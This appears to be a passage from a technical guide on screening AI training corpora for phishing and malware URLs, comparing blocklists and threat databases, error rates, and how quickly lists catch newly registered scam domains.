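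Malicious sites rarely have telltale words in their addresses, which is a bigger limitation for a builder worried about scams. The name solanaapis.com, for example, contains nothing indecent or even suspicious. A builder could add words that often appear in phishing addresses, such as "login", "verify" or "wallet", but legitimate banks and software projects use them too. Word lists also depend on language, so an English list will miss equivalent Turkish terms and may match innocent Turkish words.

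### What newer pipelines do

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) adopted part of RefinedWeb's setup for a 15-trillion-token corpus built from 96 crawl snapshots. They say the URL blocklist is meant to remove adult content. They found that models performed better after the first round of filtering, but that round also selected English pages and removed repetitive or badly formed text, so the gain can't be credited to the blocklist. The tests covered general knowledge and common sense, so a model that recommends a scam address could score just as well.

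Other corpora are built from pages already filtered with the same adult-content blocklist. *FineWeb2* (2025) starts from the pages that FineWeb's language filter set aside, about 60 per cent of the extracted documents, and *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb itself. A malicious domain that the blocklist missed can therefore enter several later corpora unless another filter removes it.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI removed pages from Dolma 3, the training corpus for its open Olmo 3 models, if their URLs contained banned words or fragments from the FineWeb and RefinedWeb lists. Given the words on those lists, most of the removed pages were presumably pornographic.

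FLUX, from March 2026, shows why the details of such a report matter. Gowtham and colleagues write in the main text that the URL stage removes domains associated with adult content, but in the technical appendix that it removes domains in any UT1 category. If they loaded only the adult category, the filter did not remove listed phishing sites. If they loaded the full list and followed the appendix, it also removed newspapers and banks.

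Their token percentages also need care, because they don't all fit the same total. They report that the UT1 stage removed 12,057 documents and 16.75 million tokens from 10,000 crawl files, or 0.26 per cent of tokens. But 16.75 million is only 0.004 per cent of the 424.9 billion input tokens given in the same table. The percentages for the URL stages all fit a total of about 6.45 billion tokens, while those for the later stages fit the full 424.9 billion. This could be because the URL figures come from a much smaller sample.

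If so, the UT1 stage removed roughly 0.3 per cent of documents, assuming documents of average length, the same order of magnitude as in the RefinedWeb test. If the count covers all 10,000 files, the share is about 0.005 per cent, some 140 times lower than RefinedWeb's. A builder who got that result should suspect a broken lookup before concluding that the crawl was clean. Running the filter on a few pages from listed domains would help check this.

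After applying its URL filters, FLUX deletes addresses written out in the text. This removed 73 million tokens, more than four times as many as the UT1 stage. RefinedWeb also deleted URLs from its extracted text. Neither team presents this as a security measure, but it probably does more than UT1 to stop a model from memorising a scam address. It also deletes legitimate addresses, which is a loss for programming documentation.

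### How old the list is

The date of the UT1 copy matters much more for phishing than for pornography. Between the copy used for RefinedWeb and the October 2024 mirror, the adult category grew by less than 3 per cent, while the phishing category more than tripled, from 42,445 to 135,598 entries. These totals understate the change because they don't include how many old entries Prigent removed.

The descriptions of the URL filters in RefinedWeb, FineWeb and FLUX give no date for the copy of the blocklist used. Gowtham and colleagues cite the list with the year 2024, though they ran the filter on a crawl from 2025. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, *ut1_blocklist 0.3.2*, a library that queries the list, cannot download updates automatically, so users who don't update the list by hand may be filtering with an old copy. Builders have little reason to keep an old copy, since a second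 mirror listed on Ecosyste.ms received changes as recently as January 2026.

A corpus that covers many years also needs older copies of the blocklist. When a site goes offline or changes hands, maintainers delete its entry, but its malicious pages stay in the old snapshots. In the filter that Prigent described in 2014, about 150 domains entered or left every five minutes, although that figure included outside feeds such as Spamhaus. Someone filtering a 2019 snapshot would ideally use copies of the list from 2019 and the following months as well as the current one.

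Old copies of the UT1 list may be available. Ecosyste.ms describes a mirror, dating from August 2017, that copies the list daily into an 8.5-gigabyte repository. If the repository preserves its history, a builder can look up when each domain first appeared and when it was removed, which UT1 itself doesn't record. The builder could then keep pages that an honest owner published before a scammer bought the domain. Because sites are listed only after they become malicious, the builder should also exclude pages from some period before the listing date.

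### Allowlists

An allowlist admits only pages from approved sites, so it keeps out a scammer's month-old domain even if nobody has discovered it. Blocklists are weakest against such domains. However, an allowlist also excludes every honest site that nobody has approved.

Approving sites by hand does not scale to the whole web. The August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains, and checking them at one minute each would take about 300 working years. UT1 includes a small allowlist for French libraries, which had 2,904 entries in October 2024, fewer than one for every 10,000 domains in that crawl. Builders who want a larger allowlist usually rely on other people's choices of pages. As Penedo and colleagues explain in their review of earlier corpora, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which contained pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI left out Wikipedia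 pages.

This favours whatever Reddit's users like to share. A plumber's website or a village newspaper may be good and never appear there. The loss is probably greatest in languages with few Reddit users, and it could affect most of the web, since about 60 per cent of the documents in *FineWeb2*'s source data did not meet the threshold for English. The protection is also limited, because an attacker with several accounts can easily get three points, and approving a large platform lets in everyone who publishes on it.

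Allowlists don't have to disadvantage small communities. Penedo and colleagues mention hand-picked lists of URLs as a response to automatic filters that remove too much writing by minorities. Curators who speak a language can include good sites that a classifier trained on English would reject. This works if a project can find such curators for every language it covers. It works best for languages with a small web presence, where a few hundred well-chosen sites may cover much of what exists.

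For a large general corpus, an allowlist is more useful as a supplement. A builder can use it to decide which blocklist matches to review before removal, and can apply stricter checks to domains on neither list. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier to find Common Crawl pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. This recovered many sites that nobody had linked to on Reddit, but lost the main security benefit of an allowlist, because a scammer can imitate the style of an approved page far more easily than get a new domain approved.

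## Checking URLs and files against malware and phishing databases

The phishing and malware categories in UT1 are small and partly taken from other sources. Security companies and volunteers run larger databases of malicious addresses and files, and some of these databases change every few minutes. Many drop a site once it goes offline, and some restrict commercial use or AI training.

### What the databases record

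| Database | What an entry covers | Free access | Entries for dead sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | Phishing, malware or unwanted software at a host and path | Non-commercial use, with a quota | Go when Google delists the site |
| Google Web Risk | The same kinds of threat, for businesses | 100,000 lookups a month | Go when Google delists the site |
| URLhaus | A URL that serves a malware file | Non-profit use, with a login and volume limits | Stay in one of the downloads |
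| OpenPhish | A phishing URL | A short feed | Drop out of the feed |
| PhishTank | A phishing URL confirmed by volunteers | A downloadable file | Drop out of the file |
| Spamhaus DBL | A domain, with a code for the reason | Low-volume, non-commercial queries | Expire |
| eth-phishing-detect | A scam domain aimed at cryptocurrency users | A public repository | Mostly stay |
| VirusTotal | Many scanners' verdicts on a URL, domain or file | 500 requests a day | Old reports stay |

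Safe Browsing supplies the warnings in Chrome and several other browsers. Google's *Local Database* describes separate lists for social engineering (which includes phishing), malware and unwanted software, with further lists for Android. Each update specifies which entries the user's software should add or delete and how long it should wait before requesting another update. Google's *Permitted Use* limits the free service to non-commercial work, so companies have to use the paid version, Web Risk. Google's *Web Risk* advertises scans of more than 10 billion URLs and files a day and "minimal false positives", but gives no error rate.

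Google designed Safe Browsing for addresses that appear in a browser's address bar, and tells developers not to use it for addresses that a page loads in the background, such as those of scripts and images. The endpoint in the Solana theft is more like these than like a web page. But Chen and colleagues used Safe Browsing as one of three detectors for addresses in generated code. A match is useful there, but a clean result is weak evidence that an API endpoint is safe.

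URLhaus, which the Swiss company abuse.ch runs with Spamhaus, lists URLs that directly serve malware. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* gave a total of 3,819,029 URLs in June 2026. The submission rules in abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* exclude phishing pages, adware and shortened links that only redirect. Most entries therefore lead to programs, scripts or Office documents, few of which would enter a corpus of web text. The list is more useful for finding malware links in tutorials and code, and for flagging the sites that hosted the files as suspect.

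abuse.ch regenerates its downloads every five minutes, but they go back different lengths of time. The "full" dump has only URLs that are still active or that joined the list in the past 90 days. A plain-text file has every URL known to URLhaus, without dates. The files that list whole domains cover only active sites and additions from the past 48 hours, and leave out the million most popular domains to reduce false positives. A builder filtering old snapshots needs the plain-text file, and should also start saving the dated dumps for later use.

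The licence may be a bigger obstacle. Under abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), last revised on 21 October 2026, only non-profit users with modest needs get free access, and commercial users may have to buy a subscription from Spamhaus. Nobody may use the data to "customise, train, or otherwise improve any artificial intelligence model or product" without Spamhaus's written consent. Removing malware links from a corpus arguably improves the model, even though the model is never trained on the list. Any builder, commercial or not, should therefore get that consent before filtering a corpus with URLhaus.

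OpenPhish finds phishing pages automatically, publishes a short free feed of recent ones and sells fuller feeds. PhishTank, which belongs to Cisco, relies on volunteers who submit suspicious pages and vote on them. Its download contains only confirmed pages that are still online. Neither free file is much use for checking an old web snapshot unless someone saved copies of the file at the time.

Spamhaus's Domain Block List (DBL) lists domains rather than individual pages. A program queries it through the domain name system and receives a numeric code if the domain is listed. The code distinguishes legitimate sites that someone has abused from domains used mainly for spam, phishing or malware, which helps a corpus builder decide whether to exclude the whole domain or only part of it.

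MetaMask's eth-phishing-detect lists scams aimed at cryptocurrency users, including the kind that caught the ChatGPT user. It had 187,555 entries when Chen and colleagues used it, most of them apparently for sites that no longer worked. Those old entries make it unusually helpful for filtering old snapshots. MetaMask keeps the list in a public GitHub repository, so a builder can check the change history to see when an entry was added.

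Unlike the others, VirusTotal passes each submitted URL or file to dozens of security companies' scanners and stores their verdicts. According to VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API*, free users can make 500 requests a day, at most four a minute, and may not use the results in commercial products. At that rate, checking the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl would take about 220 years. Paying customers can buy a higher limit, but for most builders VirusTotal makes more sense as a second opinion on pages that another database has flagged.

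### How to check billions of URLs

Looking up every URL through an online service is slow and expensive. Google's *Quotas and limits* lists a limit of 6,000 URL lookups a minute for each Web Risk project, so checking the 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl would take one project about eight months. Lookups cost $0.50 per 1,000 after the first 100,000 in a month. If that rate applied throughout, checking the crawl would cost about $1.07 million.

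Looking up each host once instead would take less than five days and cost about $20,000 at the same rate. But a host lookup finds only entries that cover the whole host or a parent domain, so it misses a single scam page on a blogging platform.

Downloading the list and doing most of the comparison locally avoids this problem. Yandex's *URL and hashing* explains the process for a similar service. The program first puts the URL in a standard form, then builds the addresses under which the page might be listed. For https://docs.scam.example/api/buy?id=7, it combines two hosts (docs.scam.example and scam.example) with four paths (/api/buy?id=7, /api/buy, /api/ and /) to make eight addresses.

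The program then computes a SHA-256 hash of each expression. This is a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the input changes. Google's downloadable threat lists contain only the first four bytes of each hash. For a.example.com/, those bytes are 291bc542, written as hexadecimal digits. Google's *Local List Mode* sets out the rest of the procedure:

1. The program looks for each four-byte prefix among the answers it has saved from earlier queries and that have not expired.
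2. It looks up the remaining prefixes in the downloaded list. If none match, it treats the URL as unlisted and sends nothing to the server.
3. It sends any matching prefixes to the server, which returns the full hashes that begin with them.
4. It compares the full hashes with its own and marks the URL as unsafe only if one is identical.

The last two steps are essential because many harmless addresses share a prefix with a malicious one. A four-byte prefix has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values. If a list has N entries and a page produces k expressions, the chance of an accidental match is roughly

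kN / 2³².

With eight expressions per URL and an assumed list of 1 million entries, 0.19 per cent of pages would match the local list by chance, or about 4 million pages in the August crawl. A builder who deleted every local match without confirming it would lose all of them.

Confirming the matches takes fewer queries than this suggests, because many pages share a prefix. The builder can check the whole crawl against the local list, collect the distinct prefixes that matched and query each one once. A list of 1 million entries can produce at most 1 million queries. At 6,000 a minute, they would take less than three hours, and at Web Risk's price of $50 per 1,000 hash searches, they would cost up to $50,000. Google also charges the hash-search price for ordinary URL lookups once a customer has downloaded the lists, so mixing the two methods can make those lookups 100 times more expensive.

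If the request to the server fails, Google's procedure returns "SAFE", which keeps a browser usable during an outage. In a corpus pipeline, the same rule would let through every suspect page checked while the connection was down. The builder should instead mark those pages as unchecked and try again later.

Saved copies of these lists are also less useful than saved copies of a domain blocklist. A saved copy contains only hash prefixes, and the server presumably returns full hashes only for sites that are still listed, so a builder may be unable to confirm a match from two years ago. It is better to check each snapshot soon after the crawl, store the result with its date, and check again later to catch sites that have since been listed.

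### What Octen-WebGR removed

*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer a search query with a short code, which a table converts to one of 201,231,792 URLs. Before releasing the table, the researchers removed every URL on a host or domain in UT1's adult, malware, phishing, cryptojacking or stalkerware lists. (Cryptojacking sites use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and stalkerware is software for secretly monitoring someone.) They also removed every URL in URLhaus and any containing an email address or a login credential.

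This removed 5,310,702 URLs, or 2.6 per cent, mostly because of the adult list. Xu and colleagues do not break down the rest, so the total gives no estimate of how much malware or phishing the table contained. The 2.6 per cent also isn't directly comparable with the 0.73 per cent of pages that UT1 matched in the RefinedWeb test, because the table consists of addresses that people clicked in search results.

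Xu and colleagues calculate that the screening would reduce the model's accuracy only slightly, with the share of test traffic for which it ranked the right page first falling from 59.6 to 58.7 per cent.

They had converted all URLs in their data to lower case and removed the scheme, a leading "www." and any final slash. URLhaus asks contributors to submit addresses exactly as the server delivers them, including the final slash. An exact comparison will therefore miss matches unless the builder converts the URLhaus entries the same way.

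Xu and colleagues could screen the URLs after training because their model can return only URLs that are in the table, so deleting a row prevents the model from returning that page. An ordinary language model writes URLs piece by piece and has no such table, so its developer needs to remove malicious pages before training or check the URLs in its output.

### When most flagged pages are harmless

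Suppose a builder checks 1 billion pages, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1 million, are malicious. The check flags 95 per cent of the malicious pages (its recall) and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 950,000 malicious pages and 4,995,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950,000 / 5,945,000, or about 16 per cent, so roughly five in six flagged pages are harmless.

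In general,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where r is the recall, p is the malicious share of all pages and f is the false positive rate. When malicious pages are this rare, f matters much more than r. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the example only to 17 per cent, whereas a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent.

A precision of 16 per cent can be acceptable for deleting pages from a large general corpus. The builder loses 0.5 per cent of the harmless pages and can replace them from another snapshot. The 50,000 malicious pages that got through are probably a bigger concern, especially if many came from one campaign.

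Losing harmless pages is not acceptable if the losses fall mainly on security reports or on one small language, because the filter would remove the same kinds of page from other snapshots. A builder can look for this by checking a random sample of flagged pages by hand and comparing the share of pages removed in each language, subject and type of site.

Low precision also makes the flags unsuitable for most other purposes. A classifier trained on them would learn from "malicious" examples that were mostly harmless. Using the number of flagged pages to estimate how much of the crawl was malicious would give a figure about six times too high. Publishing the flagged domains as a blocklist would be worse, because other people would block thousands of innocent sites.

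### False positives at a security vendor

The example uses invented error rates, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody knows the true status of every site. *Indicator of Benignity*, a paper by Liu, Sun and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, instead studies six years of complaints to a large security vendor. The paper doesn't name the vendor, but three of its five authors work at Palo Alto Networks. The vendor's detectors find about 1.6 million new malicious domains a day, and more than 65,000 organisations use the results in their firewalls. When staff at one of these organisations think the vendor has wrongly listed a site, they can report it, and the vendor's researchers decide whether to change the verdict.

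From 2019 to 2024, users filed 123,491 such reports, and the researchers accepted 121,073 of them, or 98 per cent. This acceptance rate is not a false positive rate. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of errors, because customers are unlikely to report a wrongly blocked site that none of them tries to visit, although a corpus builder would still lose its pages.

The figures are more useful for comparing detectors. The vendor's general-purpose detectors flagged about 5,000 domains a day and drew 8,154 accepted complaints. Detectors that look only for imitations of well-known domain names flagged about 8,000 a day and drew 810. A builder who can see why a vendor listed a domain may therefore want to trust listings made for a specific reason more than those based on general suspicion.

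Many of the accepted complaints were about sites that had once been malicious. Detectors of malicious websites accounted for 86,401 of the accepted complaints, and most of the reported sites belonged to small businesses with weak security. Attackers had broken into many of these sites, and the owners had cleaned them up by the time someone complained. If listings were dated, a corpus builder could keep the pages captured after the clean-up.

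Other complaints were about lookalike domains that a company had registered itself, or listings so old that the malicious owner had probably let the domain expire. Security testing tools caused repeated disputes because both defenders and criminals use them. The vendor usually kept the tools' domains on the list, and users reported one host name 54 times.

Errors also emerge slowly. About 10 per cent of the reports arrived within a week of detection and 23 per cent within 30 days, but half took more than 120 days. Liu and colleagues recommend running a detector for at least four months before judging its false positives. The delay is another reason to label flagged pages instead of deleting them.

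Reviewing only the entries that match the most pages, as RefinedWeb did, won't find most of these mistakes. Users reported 97.7 per cent of the host names only once, and nearly all were on different registered domains. The review would probably find weebly.com, a website-building platform whose subdomains drew 2,125 complaints, but the next domain, blogspot.com, drew only 146.

Exempting popular sites has limited value for the same reason. Liu and colleagues compared the reported domains with several public rankings, such as the Alexa and Majestic top million, which together covered only about 38 per cent of them. About half of the reported domains ranked below the top 5 million in data from Chrome users. Exempting enough sites to cover most of the errors would also let in many malicious ones.

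Liu and colleagues therefore built IOBHunter, a program that searches the web for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate. It accepts evidence only if it can trace the source to a government organisation, directly or through other trusted sites, because anyone can create a page endorsing a scam. For example, if a government directory lists a trade association, and the association lists a small firm's website, the program could accept the firm's site as genuine.

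In a two-month trial in 2025, IOBHunter found trusted evidence for 6,571 of about 15 million flagged host names, a tiny share. The vendor's researchers confirmed that 4,338 of these were false positives. Another 2,051, nearly a third, belonged to legitimate owners but had been compromised and were involved in malicious activity, so a builder should not restore a page just because its owner is genuine. In the other 182 cases, the evidence was wrong, mainly because of language model hallucinations.

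Some users argued that a site was harmless because it was empty, returned a "404" error or redirected to Google. Attackers often show these responses to anyone they suspect of investigating them, so none of these is a good reason for a corpus builder to remove a domain from a blocklist.

### Why databases disagree and how to combine them

Databases sometimes disagree because they have different purposes. URLhaus rejects phishing pages and PhishTank accepts only those, so a site that appears in just one of them may be correctly classified in both. Databases also differ in which sites they see, how often they recheck them, and whether they list a page or a whole domain.

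Others are genuine omissions. Liu and colleagues found that VirusTotal missed a notable number of malicious domains compared with the 25 sources their vendor used, although users often cited a clean VirusTotal report as proof that a site was harmless. Chen and colleagues found that language models produced links to scam sites that were on neither of the study's starting lists. The maintainers of eth-phishing-detect later confirmed 62 of these sites and added them to their list. The models' training data ended before August 2024, so some of the sites had probably been online for more than a year without being added.

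Agreement between databases can also mislead, because they share data. abuse.ch passes URLhaus submissions to antivirus companies and blocklist providers. Liu and colleagues suspect that their vendor's verdicts spread to outside feeds, including VirusTotal. If five scanners flag a site because they all copied one report, the builder has only one piece of evidence.

A common way to combine databases is to count how many flag a page and exclude it above some threshold. Suppose there are three databases, each with a recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and that they make mistakes independently. For the same 1 billion pages as before, the results would be:

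| Pages to exclude | Malicious pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one particular database | 600,000 | 999,000 | 38% |
| Flagged by any of the three | 936,000 | 2,994,000 | 24% |
| Flagged by at least two | 648,000 | 2,995 | 99.5% |
| Flagged by all three | 216,000 | 1 | Nearly 100% |

In the table, requiring two votes gives slightly better recall than a single database and almost no false positives. But if two of the databases were copies of the third, every rule would give the same result as the first row. Real databases fall between these two cases, so a second vote helps less than the table suggests.

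Liu and colleagues note that VirusTotal has no agreed detection threshold, and some users in their study dismissed one to three detections as probable mistakes. By contrast, Chen and colleagues counted an address as malicious if any of their three detectors flagged it. This rule favours recall, which suits a search for dangerous addresses but could remove too many pages from a corpus.

The right threshold depends on how much useful data the builder would lose by excluding the site. One vote may be enough to exclude a little-known domain that appeared shortly before the crawl, because it is unlikely to contain much of value. For an established site or one with many users, the builder could require two votes from sources that don't share data, or a single report that identifies the exact page. The builder could test whether these rules work on the corpus by manually checking a few hundred pages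 at each number of votes.

The number of detections also changes over time as scanners add threats they had missed, correct mistakes or stop flagging sites that their owners have cleaned. A dataset builder should store each scanner's verdict and its date, because a total such as "3 detections" can't be corrected later if one scanner turns out to have copied another.

### Scanning code with antivirus software

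URL databases are little help in screening code that comes from copies of repositories. BigCode, an open research project, therefore scanned the files themselves when it built The Stack v2, the source code collection used to train its StarCoder2 models. It used ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and removed a tiny share of the files.

ClamAV compares files with a database of signatures. The simplest kind is a hash of a whole file, which identifies an exact copy but fails if a single character changes. Other signatures describe a sequence of bytes or a combination of sequences, so they can recognise altered versions. Dataset builders should scan the original files, because removing comments or changing the spacing can stop both kinds of signature from matching.

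abuse.ch also publishes ClamAV signatures for malware addresses in URLhaus and updates them every minute. These can find a dangerous link inside an otherwise harmless script, but they cover only active and recent addresses. For older code, a builder can extract every URL and compare it with the plain-text URLhaus file. This takes more work but also makes it possible to check the addresses against phishing and scam lists.

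URLhaus offers another file with hashes of everything its checks have downloaded from listed addresses. These hashes should not go straight into a filter, because abuse.ch warns that some of the downloaded files are harmless. A cleaned-up site may return anything at the old address. If it returns a common software library, filtering on its hash would remove that library from the corpus.

A code corpus with few detections can still be unsafe. Most antivirus signatures target programs and documents that infect a computer, which a corpus of source code mostly leaves out. The script in the Solana theft used only ordinary commands, and a signature would probably have caught it only if someone had already reported the address in it.

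Antivirus software also flags files that security researchers need. Many repositories contain the EICAR test string, harmless text that antivirus companies agreed to detect so that people could check whether their software works. Others contain real malware samples for study or published examples of attacks. Before deleting the flagged files, a builder should group them by signature and inspect the most common groups, since a single test-file signature could account for a large share of the detections.

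## Why lists fall behind newly registered domains

Scammers usually use a domain only briefly. They register the name, put up a site, bring people to it, and move to another name once browsers and email services start blocking the first. Blocklist maintainers tend to add these domains late because they need some evidence of harm first.

Lists also have to deal with a great many names. The fullest recent count is in *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose, 2026), a letter that presents a study by the consulting firm Interisle to the board of ICANN, which oversees domain names. In 2025, people registered 84,961,989 domains under generic top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .top that don't belong to a country. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of these domains (10 per cent) had appeared on blocklists, mainly the eight that Interisle monitors. That is about 23,000 for each day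 of 2025. Interisle judged that criminals had bought about 98 per cent of the blocklisted names themselves and had hacked the rest.

The security vendor in the study by Liu and colleagues counted 1.6 million new malicious domains a day. Those can't all be new registrations, because people registered only about 233,000 generic domains a day in 2025. The vendor's figure presumably includes individual hosts and older domains.

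### From registration to listing

Attackers don't always use a new domain at once. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Among those that attackers had apparently registered themselves, 7.4 per cent appeared within a day of registration and 29.9 per cent within a week, but the median was 60 days, and a tenth took more than 403 days. These delays are measured to the date VirusTotal first recorded a domain, and its scanners may have flagged it later. The study also treats domains older than three years as hacked sites, so the figures leave out any that attackers had kept for longer.

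Some criminals deliberately leave new domains unused for months until they look established, because many security systems distrust young domains. According to Rose, blocklists added 2.32 million domains between June and December 2025 that had been registered in 2024, at least five months earlier.

A phishing attack moves much faster once the site is live and the emails have gone out. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages over one year. On average, the last victim arrived 21 hours after the first. Anti-phishing services detected the attack about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. These figures are old and cover only phishing.

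Newer studies mostly count from registration, because registries record that date and nobody records when a site went live. They therefore overstate the listing delay by the time the domain sat unused. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months to October 2024. Most came from the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from banks, internet providers and security firms. Domains that attackers seemed to have registered themselves reached a list a median of 16.3 days after registration, but the mean was 206.4 days, so a minority must have taken much longer.

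Domains classed as hacked had a median age of 86 days when they reached a list. This is a poor measure of detection time, because a hacked site may have been legitimate for most of that period. It also casts some doubt on the classification, because half of these supposedly legitimate sites were less than three months old when listed. Lim and colleagues counted a domain as the attacker's own if it contained a brand name, resembled one, contained no English words, or belonged to a bulk purchase. They classed all other domains as hacked, which probably includes many scam domains with ordinary English names.

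The delay also varied with the brand the site imitated. The median was 1.4 days for the US Postal Service and 440.4 days for Microsoft. Part of the gap may be because attackers had registered 90 per cent of the postal-service domains themselves but only 51 per cent of the Microsoft ones, and a hacked site can be many years old when someone attacks it.

A domain on one list isn't necessarily on the others. OpenPhish added the same domains a median of 4.1 days after APWG, and PhishTank 4.4 days after. The median for phishunt.io, another feed, was 930.8 days, but this is probably an artefact of the data collection. Lim and colleagues had APWG's entries from July 2021 but the other feeds' entries only from the end of May 2024. If APWG listed a domain in July 2021, its first recorded appearance on another feed would be almost three years later, even if that feed had added it sooner.

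Blocklists were recently late to list many domains ending in .bond. In November and December 2025, the Japanese registrar GMO registered more than a million .bond names, nearly all generated by a program, at about $0.75 each. Rose reports that blocklists began adding these names faster only in late March 2026. If some of the sites were already online in January, a dataset builder who filtered that month's snapshot in February would have kept most of their pages.

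### Takedown and replacement

Listing a domain protects people who use the list but leaves the site online. To take it down, the registrar, or the registry that runs the top-level domain (such as .com), has to suspend the name. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains disappeared from the register of active names an average of 11.5 days after listing.

Interisle's figures are much worse. By September 2025, only 16.3 per cent of the listed .pink domains in its study and 9 per cent of the listed .gift domains were no longer registered. For .loan, 7.2 per cent were gone within a year of registration. The two sets of results are compatible if the 11.5-day average covers only domains that were taken down, since a domain that is still online has no end date.

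Faster takedowns may not discourage attackers much. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated by ICANN, compared phishing registrations across registrars and top-level domains. Takedown speed made little difference to the number of malicious domains, possibly because a phishing site can earn far more in a few hours than its domain cost.

Malicious domains were more common where registration was cheaper and more convenient. Each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49 per cent more malicious domains, free extras such as web hosting with 88 per cent more, and an API that lets a program register names or open accounts with 401 per cent more. Strict limits on who could register were associated with 63 per cent fewer. These are correlations from a regression model, and the sample of 28,000 domains, from August 2023 to January 2024, contains only names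 that were taken down within a month of listing.

When a source of cheap domain names closes, attackers move to another. The company Freenom gave away names under .tk and four other endings until early 2023. Lim and colleagues counted 10,931 attacker-registered .tk phishing domains in 2022 and only 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Over the same period, the number of such domains under .shop, where a name could cost as little as a dollar, rose from 2,790 to 11,081.

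The newer generic endings hold 12 per cent of the market, but Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) attributes nearly half of all domains reported for cybercrime to them. Most .mobi names registered in 2025 (62.8 per cent) ended up on blocklists, compared with 34.6 per cent for .top and 4.9 per cent for .com. Yet .com still had more blocklisted names than any other ending, at 1.93 million, so excluding cheap endings from a corpus would still leave many scam domains in it.

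Criminals often buy names in bulk, although estimates of how often differ enormously because researchers define a bulk purchase differently.

| Study | What counts as a bulk purchase | Share of malicious domains |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Same time, same registrar and similar names | 7.9% of phishing domains |
| Mashood and Nabeel | At least five from one registrar on one day | 77.9% of attackers' own domains |
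| Rose | At least ten from one registrar, no more than ten minutes apart | 88% of listed domains |

The looser definitions can group domains bought by unrelated people. The registrar Namecheap sold 816,805 domains in 2025 that later appeared on blocklists, or about 1.5 a minute, so ten in a row could easily fall within the time limit by chance. Interisle notes that the domains in a set usually also share name servers and a style of spelling, which makes coincidence less likely. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) gives a middle figure of 37 per cent for the share of phishing domains that came through bulk registration services.

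Buyers on this scale generate the names with a program. FUNNULL, which hosts websites for investment scammers in South-East Asia, registered many of the names from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. It also spread neighbouring numbers across domain endings, registrars and dates so that no single company saw the whole pattern. For example, it bought 12529.loan and 12538.loans from different registrars 27 days apart. Another buyer registered at least 350,000 .bond names made of ordinary words and a number, such as security-apps-25597.bond. A filter that looks for random letters would probably miss these names.

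Attackers who register a new domain can keep the rest of their operation in place. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) found that over 80 per cent of the IP addresses hosting malicious domains on a given day had also hosted them in the previous week. The Solana scammers also needed only a new name when they moved from solanaapis.com to solanaapis.net.

Few owners renew these names after the first year. Owners renewed 0.5 per cent of expiring .bond names in 2025, compared with 67 per cent across all generic endings. Names that are not renewed go back on sale.

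### Free hosting

An attacker doesn't need to buy a domain, because website builders, blogging services and app hosts let people publish for free under the company's own domain. CircleID's *Phishers Exploit Cybercrime Supply Chain Despite Availability of Effective Countermeasures* (2024) reported a sharp rise in phishing through such services. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned addresses from OpenPhish, a major phishing feed, between 23 April and 15 August 2026. Of 30,878 scans, 14,633, or 47 per cent, were of pages on free hosts, though a page scanned twice counts twice. In a second feed, from Turkey's cybersecurity authority, the share was 18 per cent.

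Blocking the registered domain isn't an option on these shared platforms, so a list has to include each account separately. An attacker who loses one account can open another for free.

Free hosting also hides the usual signs of a new scam. The domain's age, registrar and IP address belong to the platform, so a phishing page on an established blogging service would look as old as the service. Çolhak and colleagues therefore left these features out when they compared phishing and harmless pages on free hosts. On other sites, age was very informative. Where the registration date was known, 21 per cent of phishing scans involved a domain no more than a week old, while 91.5 per cent of harmless scans involved one older than five years.

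The studies of registered domains give little evidence of how quickly lists add phishing pages on free hosting platforms. Lim and colleagues removed popular domains, including hosting platforms, before their analysis. Interisle counts a platform once however many phishing pages it hosts, so its total of 8.5 million also omits most free-hosted phishing.

### Domains that never reach a list

A dataset builder can recheck a snapshot against newer lists to find domains that were listed late, but domains that no list includes need a different remedy.

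Measuring the second failure requires a set of malicious domains from another source. In May 2025, when the US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL, the FBI published more than 332,000 domain names it had found on the group's systems. According to Rose, only 56.6 per cent of them appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors, before or after the FBI published its list. A builder using all eight blocklists would have missed the other 144,000 or so.

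Interisle also started from blocklisted domains and searched for others that the same buyer had probably registered. A related domain had to be registered through the same registrar, usually within ten minutes of the previous one, and share its hosting and distinctive naming pattern. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

| Group | On a blocklist | Related but not listed | Share listed |
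|---|---|---|---|
| .loan | 76,892 | 31,777 | 71% |
| .pink | 22,987 | 8,798 | 72% |
| .gift | 528 | 332 | 61% |
| Telegram phishing under .pink, names starting with "teleg" | 77 | 364 | 17% |
| Telegram phishing under .pink, thirteen random letters | 6 | 176 | 3% |

Blocklist coverage varies widely between campaigns within the large groups. Blocklists missed nearly everything in the two sets of Telegram phishing sites, even though the names in each set followed an obvious pattern. Some of the gaps look arbitrary. For instance, Spamhaus listed 22319.pink and 22320.pink, but none of the sources had 22317.pink or 22322.pink. A builder who relied on the 72 per cent figure for .pink as a whole would badly overestimate the protection against either Telegram campaign.

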